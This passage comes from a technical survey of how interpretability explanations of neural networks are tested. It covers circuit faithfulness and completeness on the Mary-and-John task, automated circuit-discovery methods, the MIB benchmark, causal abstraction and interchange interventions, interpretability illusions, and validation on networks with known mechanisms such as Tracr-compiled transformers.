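| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | "to" | Read "Mary" and raise its logit |
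| Backup name mover heads | "to" | Take over if the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name mover heads | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they read |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads began to do the same job. The negative heads lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

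With all heads outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This test left all the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task at all when researchers ablate every MLP after the first layer. So the circuit is sufficient only together with MLPs that the study did not explain.

The results for completeness were mixed. The circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's when the researchers removed random subsets of heads or whole classes of heads from both. But they also searched for the worst case and found subsets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Every head passed the minimality check, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

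Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler circuit even though it omits heads known to affect the output. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

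Later work refined parts of this account. Wang and colleagues had found that the four S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurs. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to assign each signal to whole heads, and matched position to three of the heads and the name to the fourth. Directions within the heads separated the signals better than whole heads did, so the head may be too coarse a unit for this step. Other researchers turned the circuit into a list of edges, automated the search for it and tested whether all its edges are needed.

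### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, but a computer can search for one by optimising a faithfulness score. Automated methods differ mainly in how they estimate each edge's importance.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts at the output and works back through the network, ablating one edge at a time. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. They tested it on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which human researchers had also found. It runs the model again for every edge, so it is slow on large models. It also tests each edge with others already removed, so the result can depend on the order of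 testing.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces these separate experiments with an estimate. If L is the score of interest and e an edge's activation, changing e to e′ should change L by about

(e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge, and the method keeps the edges with the largest values. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly, which is often wrong. On a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27).

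EAP fails when the slope at the original prompt is zero, even if L changes sharply further along. Hanna and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which average the slope at several points, typically five, between the paired prompt and the original. This also makes KL divergence usable as the score, since it is zero in the unablated model and has no slope there. The change made the most difference on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued an essential edge from the input to the first MLP. On IOI, both versions levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, measured by logit difference, while circuits based on true ablation effects quickly passed 0.8.

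*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced another approach, which learns which edges to keep. Each edge has a weight between 0 and 1 that blends its original and replacement values. Training pushes as many weights as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the model's, and then rounds them all to 0 or 1. Because the method adjusts all the edges together, it can account for interactions between them. On IOI with varied sentence patterns, its circuits were as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found circuits of about 1,500 edges for evaluating logical expressions. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on separate prompts, whereas earlier studies had typically scored a circuit on the same prompts they used to find it.

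These methods start from scratch for each behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a single program to remove edges from GPT-2 small on twelve behaviours. The program then found reasonably faithful circuits for seven new behaviours without further training, though these circuits were larger and took more compute than those from a dedicated search.

All of these methods can miss components that make the right answer less likely. In Conmy and colleagues' tests on IOI, ACDC never found the negative name mover heads when it optimised the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds, which keep many more edges.

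### Testing published circuits

A faithfulness of 87% sounds high, but the number alone doesn't show whether the remaining 13% matters, or whether a random circuit might do as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such questions into statistical tests. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. The test allows a deviation of 10 percentage points.
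- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the network does on an input should say nothing about how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known code, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

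| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: share of x's in a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continue a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The other two circuits found by humans come from much smaller transformers, so the ideal may fit toy models better than models trained on ordinary text.

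The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on 70% of inputs fails, while one that scores far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data showed no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real violation.

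Two further tests compare a circuit with random circuits. The human-found circuits for IOI and the later-year task were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating the human-found circuits also did more damage than ablating equally many edges from outside them. However, when the replacement values came from paired prompts, ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

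The published circuits also contained many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. The evidence suggests that these circuits contain edges that matter much more than most, but that their boundaries are imprecise.

### A common benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new methods on one or two tasks with their own definitions of faithfulness, which made results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, standardises the prompts, the paired prompts and the metrics. Its four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A fifth model, based on the earlier benchmark InterpBench, was trained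 to contain a known IOI circuit. MIB has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

In the circuit track, a method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. Let f(k) be the normalised logit-difference score of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges. MIB then reports two numbers:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

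The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the model in either direction, so zero is best. Only CMD measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, for example, the best original method reached a CPR of 3.20. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, so these circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model does. This can happen when a circuit omits parts like the negative name movers.

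Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average. Its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Learned masks came close where there was enough compute to train them. EAP-IG only approximates the effect of each edge, yet measuring every effect exactly did not always give the best circuit. One reason may be that exact measurement tests each edge separately, which is a poor guide to what happens when thousands of edges are removed at once.

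The variable track uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a specific variable. For 17 + 25, a proposed explanation might include a variable for the carried 1. Suppose a researcher replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds this variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the explanation is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such interventions that produce the predicted answer. The track also includes questions about the continent, country and language of cities.

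The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds suitable directions by training on such interventions. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, here meaning the individual entries of an activation vector. The same training procedure chose which features or neurons to swap. The table gives average scores across layers for Gemma 2 2B, in per cent.

| What researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Multiple-choice answer |
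|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 95 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 | 84 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 49 | 53 | 73 |
| The whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 61 |

DAS has an advantage because it can fit its directions to the variable, whereas the SAEs were already trained. The comparison with neurons is fairer, and it counts against the claim that SAEs find the units a model computes with. But it covers only variables that researchers picked in advance, so it doesn't test whether SAEs help people find variables nobody had thought of. Low scores can also be hard to interpret. No method did well on the carried 1, which could mean that the methods missed it or that the models don't use one.

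In the variable track, Mueller and colleagues left out every example that the model got wrong, so a high score shows only that an explanation accounts for the model's correct answers.

Later in 2025, four other teams tried to improve on these results in a shared task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on the teams' ten methods in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. In the circuit track, one team combined the scores of several existing methods and raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. No method was best on both measures. In the variable track, adding nonlinear functions to DAS raised the average scores for the three city attributes in Llama 3.1 8B from 75, 58 and 63% to as much as 84, 70 and 72%. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear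 methods can be flexible enough to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, and call for further controls.

### Human-found circuits as the answer key

A method that searches for faithful circuits will tend to score well on faithfulness, so researchers also want to test it on a measure it did not optimise. Many compare its circuits with ones that people worked out by hand. Conmy and colleagues counted how often ACDC agreed with the published circuit about whether an edge belonged. Syed and colleagues also used published circuits as ground truth. Khadka still did so in 2026, and reported that the program's circuits contained 7 of 7 known heads for choosing a gendered pronoun and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. Khadka argues that because people found those heads without using the program's reward, recovering them shows that the circuits capture the real mechanism.

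That argument holds only if the human analysis was right. Conmy and colleagues warn that their reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. Their version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges. If about 20% of those are dispensable, as Shi and colleagues found, a method that correctly left them out would be marked wrong on about 200 edges. It would also lose points for finding a real edge that people had missed. The score therefore measures agreement with earlier researchers, and beyond a certain point a better method would score worse.

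The check is also not fully independent, because people found the reference circuits largely by ablating parts of a model on template sentences and watching the output, as the automated methods do. If this procedure makes a systematic error, such as missing backup parts that act only when others fail, the human and automated circuits can both contain that error and still agree.

Overlap can mislead even when the reference circuit is sound, because a few edges may matter far more than the rest. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming the country of a capital city with the circuit for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. Although the overlap between their parts was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-city task, while the capital-city circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

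Language models that do interpretability research add another problem, since they may have seen the published circuits in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including the name mover and S-inhibition heads, and lists heads by number as the "canonical" ones. GPT-5 credits the circuit to Anthropic, although Wang and most of the team worked at Redwood Research. If an AI agent can recall a published circuit, its success in reporting that circuit is poor evidence that it could find an unknown one.

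Published circuits are still useful as a rough check, especially when the evidence for them goes beyond ablation. For the name mover heads, for example, the evidence also includes where they read from and the weights that make them copy. A search on IOI has probably gone wrong if it misses these heads, but it may well be right if it differs from the published circuit on a minor edge.

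## The view that each step of the explanation must match a step in the network

Two programs can give the same output on every input and still work differently. To add three numbers, one program can compute a + b and then add c, while another computes b + c and then adds a. Similarly, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly even when researchers are wrong about what its parts compute. On this view, researchers should test an explanation at its intermediate steps. If they claim that a network first computes a + b, some part of its activations should hold that sum, and changing that part should have the same effect in the network as changing a + b has in the arithmetic.

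### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, make this precise with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. Researchers write their explanation as a small program H with named variables. They then align each variable with a set of activations in the network N and supply a function τ that translates the values of those activations into values of the variable. H is an abstraction of N if, for every input x and every intervention that sets activations I to values i,

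τ(N with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x).

In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and intervening on the program.

Nobody can try every intervention, so researchers use interchange interventions. Call the input on which the network runs the base input b, and the one that supplies the replacement value the source input s. Let N(b; s) be the network's output on b after the swap, and H(b; s) the program's output after the corresponding swap. With n possible inputs and one swapped variable, interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is

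IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[τ(N(b; s)) = H(b; s)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. In practice, researchers estimate it from a sample of pairs. An IIA of 100% on every possible pair would mean that the program predicts the effect of every such swap. If the output is only "true" or "false", an IIA of about 50% may be no better than guessing.

### A worked example

Suppose a network adds three numbers without error, and researchers think it first computes S = a + b and stores the sum in an activation h. They run the network on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record h. They then run it on the base input (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6, but replace h with the recorded value. If their explanation is right, S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

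The output depends on what h really holds. The table assumes that the network adds whatever h leaves out from the base input.

| What h holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 |

An output of 9, 15 or 6 refutes the hypothesis and gives a clue to what h holds instead. But the last row also gives 12, even though the hypothesis is wrong, because the source exceeds the base by 3 in both a and c. With (4, 5, 10) as the source, the hypothesis still predicts 12, while a network that stores b + c in h would output 1 + 15 = 16. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and so is a high IIA unless the rival explanations predict different outputs for some of the pairs.

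Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses a similar addition network and points out that a network can score perfectly on ordinary inputs while its IIA is imperfect. Such a network has found a good solution that differs from the one in the researchers' program.

### Learning which part to swap

The example assumed that a single activation holds S. Geiger and colleagues show with a very small network how this assumption can fail. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden values are

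h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. To test whether h₁ stands for p, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping p makes both inputs true, so the answer should be "true". But after the swap h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, and the network still answers "false".

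The network keeps p and q separate, but not in individual hidden values, because its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees and so mix them. If researchers rotate the hidden values back, swap the first coordinate and then reapply the original rotation, every swap has the predicted effect.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS, the method from Geiger and colleagues that did best in MIB's variable track, learns it. For a base activation h_b and a source activation h_s, DAS computes

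h* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s).

R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. The network continues from h*, and gradient descent adjusts R to make its output closer to the program's prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed. When the variable has only one coordinate, the formula becomes

h* = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v,

where v is a direction of length one. Researchers still have to choose the layer and the number of coordinates, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which its authors tried on the language model Alpaca, learns the number as well.

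Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious program first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with this program that had an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. For a program that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50%. These figures are for the training data. Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the learned representation of "the first pair matches" could be broken down into a representation of the first object's identity, and again got only about 50%. The network therefore seems to represent the relation itself.

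The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". A variable for "the first word implies the second" reached an IIA of 100%. But the representation also split into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model was storing the two words separately, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The variable's name was plausible but misleading despite the perfect score, and only testing a finer explanation revealed this.

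### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests a prediction that the output will change in a certain way, whereas causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, tests predictions that it will not change. If an activation carries only a + b, the activation from any input with the same a + b should work equally well in its place. If an activation is irrelevant to the task, the replacement can come from any input. Researchers resample every activation as freely as their hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

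One hypothesis about the adding network is that one activation holds a + b and another holds c. To test this on the input (1, 2, 3), researchers can replace the first activation with its value from (0, 3, 7), where a + b is also 3, and the second with its value from (8, 4, 3), where c is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 3 + 3 = 6. If the network instead stores a in the first activation and b + c in the second, the output becomes 0 + 7 = 7.

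For a language model, the usual measure is the share of loss recovered, where loss is the model's average prediction error:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. If the model's loss is 0.5, the shuffled loss 2.5 and the scrubbed loss 1.0, the hypothesis recovers 75%. Errors on different inputs can cancel out, as with the average logit difference, so recovering 75% doesn't mean the hypothesis explains three quarters of the computation.

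Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a network that checks whether brackets balance. The test penalises a hypothesis for treating too much as interchangeable, but not for being vague. If researchers allow a replacement only when the whole input is identical, nothing changes and they recover 100% of the loss without explaining anything. A score is therefore informative only if they also report how much the hypothesis allowed them to replace.

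### Four axioms for a valid explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that IIA and causal scrubbing judge an explanation by the final output. Neither method directly compares the network's intermediate states with the program's. They propose four axioms for checking both the intermediate states and the output.

The network N and the program H are each split into k consecutive steps. N[1..i] means the first i steps of the network, N[i] means step i alone, and N[i+1..k] means the remaining steps. Two translators connect the network and the program at each step. αᵢ turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, and γᵢ turns symbols back into activations. Each equation must hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

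| Axiom | Equation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(N[1..i](x)) = H[1..i](α₀(x)) | The program, run from the start, predicts the network's state after step i |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(N[1..i](x)) = H[i](αᵢ₋₁(N[1..i−1](x))) | Step i of the program predicts that state from the network's actual state one step earlier |
| Prefix replaceability | N(x) = N[i+1..k](γᵢ(H[1..i](α₀(x)))) | The output stays the same when the program replaces the first i steps |
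| Component replaceability | N(x) = N[i+1..k](γᵢ(H[i](αᵢ₋₁(N[1..i−1](x))))) | The output stays the same when the program replaces step i alone |

The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors can build up. Each step of a program might be nearly right when it starts from the network's true state, but the whole program might still diverge from the network.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. In this problem, a formula consists of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₂", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 assignments to try. The model was right 99.76% of the time. In their explanation, the first layer groups the symbols into clauses. In the second layer, each of 34 neurons responds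 to formulas satisfied by particular assignments, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

They compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if at least one assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also capture cases where a satisfying assignment makes a neuron less active. The table shows the error rates ε, as upper 95% confidence limits, for the step that ends at these neurons.

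| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts the neurons' states (equivalence) | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacement leaves the output unchanged (replaceability) | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simpler description is worse at predicting what happens inside the network but slightly better at preserving the answer, so a test based only on outputs would have scored it higher.

The axioms still leave researchers with choices that affect the result, such as which differences between activations to ignore. To get these low replaceability errors, Palumbo and colleagues had to set each active neuron to 2, although they counted a neuron as active from 0.5. Without this amplification, replacing the step changed 13.5% of answers for the simple lists and 24.9% for the decision trees. In a second case study, they checked a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. It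 passed with an error of about 0.03% when they treated two states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the equivalence error was 100%.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A swap could also succeed by creating a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that has three hidden values:

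h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The network copies its input to its output (y = x) through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

The next swap is along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected value with the dormant one. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though h₃ has not changed, because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs changed h₂ to a value it never has on a normal input.

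This can easily happen in the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons but write to a residual stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction in which GPT-2 small encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second in the Mary-and-John sentences. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They tested the directions on new names and sentence patterns. The table shows the share of the logit difference that each swap removed. At 100% the model's average preference for the right name is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

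| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the direction's disconnected part, meaning the part that does not affect where the name mover heads read from. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the stream direction and reject the MLP direction as an illusion. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

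Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected component. For example, they apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Removing its disconnected component lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so even this direction seems to fail the test.

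This calculation depends on whether the vector is rescaled after the disconnected part is removed. The removal leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than one, and Wu and colleagues swap along this shortened vector. If it is first rescaled to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values and both directions reduce to it. The copying network therefore illustrates the mechanism but can't validate the test. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction in this network is artificial, because rotating the hidden values makes the two directions exchange roles.

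Wu and colleagues' other main criticism concerns the real model. They regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 small does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing almost half the logit difference is a lot for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. Whoever is right about that, swapping the whole MLP activation did not move the model towards the other name. This is good evidence that the MLP does not supply the position signal on normal inputs, though the learned direction appeared to show that it did.

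Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the slope of the output with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, swapping the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, and swapping only along a unit direction v changes it by (w·v)(v·Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together change the output in the opposite direction. In a simple example with the same form as Makelov and colleagues' case, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). Swapping the whole activation then has no effect, but swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by ½ and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −½.

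DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. On almost all tasks, swapping the direction that DAS learned just before the output had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. On film reviews in one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect was three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to target the effect of replacing the entire input. They recommend comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. By that comparison, even the effect of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept looks somewhat inflated, at 141% against 124% for the whole state.

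The comparison is simplest when the hypothesis predicts that the model will give the source's own answer. In the addition example, the hypothesis predicts a difference between swapping the part and swapping the whole, since the correct swap of S gives 12 and swapping everything would give 15.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map between activations and variables to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, one can align any network with any algorithm for the task under five assumptions:

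- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some networks. The adding network helps show why the theorem holds. If an activation identifies the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover a, b and c from it and calculate a + b itself. After a swap, the map can choose an activation that makes the network output 12. The swap then has the predicted effect even if the network never computed a + b.

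The theorem proves that such a map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps had failed in the third layer, but nonlinear maps reached almost 100% IIA in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights. Such a network is a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, so a high score on it must come from the method. Geiger and colleagues had already seen a weaker form of this effect with linear maps. DAS could not raise IIA above chance on small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

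Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the Mary-and-John one. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, it aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start. The random networks can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. Alignment can therefore succeed under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

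The maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the order. The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object was also hard to fit. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps were too small.

Sutter and colleagues propose restricting the maps as a remedy. If researchers have reason to think a variable is linearly encoded, they can allow only linear maps. Otherwise they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so. Linear maps gave more plausible results in the Pythia experiments, where IIA rose roughly as the model's own ability improved and came close to 100% only after full training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear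 map may learn part of the task.

Restricting the maps to linear ones may exclude little in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. But a search limited to linear maps could not have found one. More flexible maps must be compared against random weights and tested on unfamiliar inputs. The nonlinear versions of DAS that raised scores in Arad and colleagues' shared task would have to pass both checks before the gains could count as evidence about the models.

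## The view that methods must be tested on networks whose mechanism is known

Faithfulness and IIA both measure how well an explanation fits a network. Neither measures how often the method that produced the explanation gives wrong ones that happen to fit. To find that out, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. A laboratory likewise checks a new thermometer in melting ice before using it on a liquid of unknown temperature. If it reads 8°C in the ice, consistent readings elsewhere don't show that it is accurate. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare interpretability research without such checks to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

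### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

A well-known test of this kind comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which engineers understand at every level from the flow of instructions down to single transistors. In a simulation, they could record and change all 3,510 transistors while the processor started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). They then analysed the data as neuroscientists would analyse brain data.

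| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | They perform simple operations, such as addition, that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
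| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

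The first method is equivalent to ablation, and the second resembles labelling a neuron by the inputs that activate it. None of the methods recovered the chip's organisation. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and passes it to an arithmetic unit built from adders, which are themselves built from logic gates. If the design had not been known, a "Donkey Kong transistor" would have looked like a discovery.

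Starting a game involves many operations at once, which made the test harder for the methods. Jonas and Kording expect that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers avoid part of this problem by choosing narrow tasks like the Mary-and-John sentences.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner and colleagues' software, Tracr, produces transformers with a known mechanism by converting a program into weights. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. This one computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x":

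```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x", the steps are:

| Token | is_x | Values averaged | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
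| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns operations on single tokens into MLPs and operations that combine positions into attention heads. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. The compiled model's stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first layer's MLP writes `is_x`. An attention head in the second layer puts equal weight on the selected positions and writes the average as `frac_prevs`. The remaining attention and MLP steps do nothing. A correct method should therefore report one MLP that feeds one attention head.

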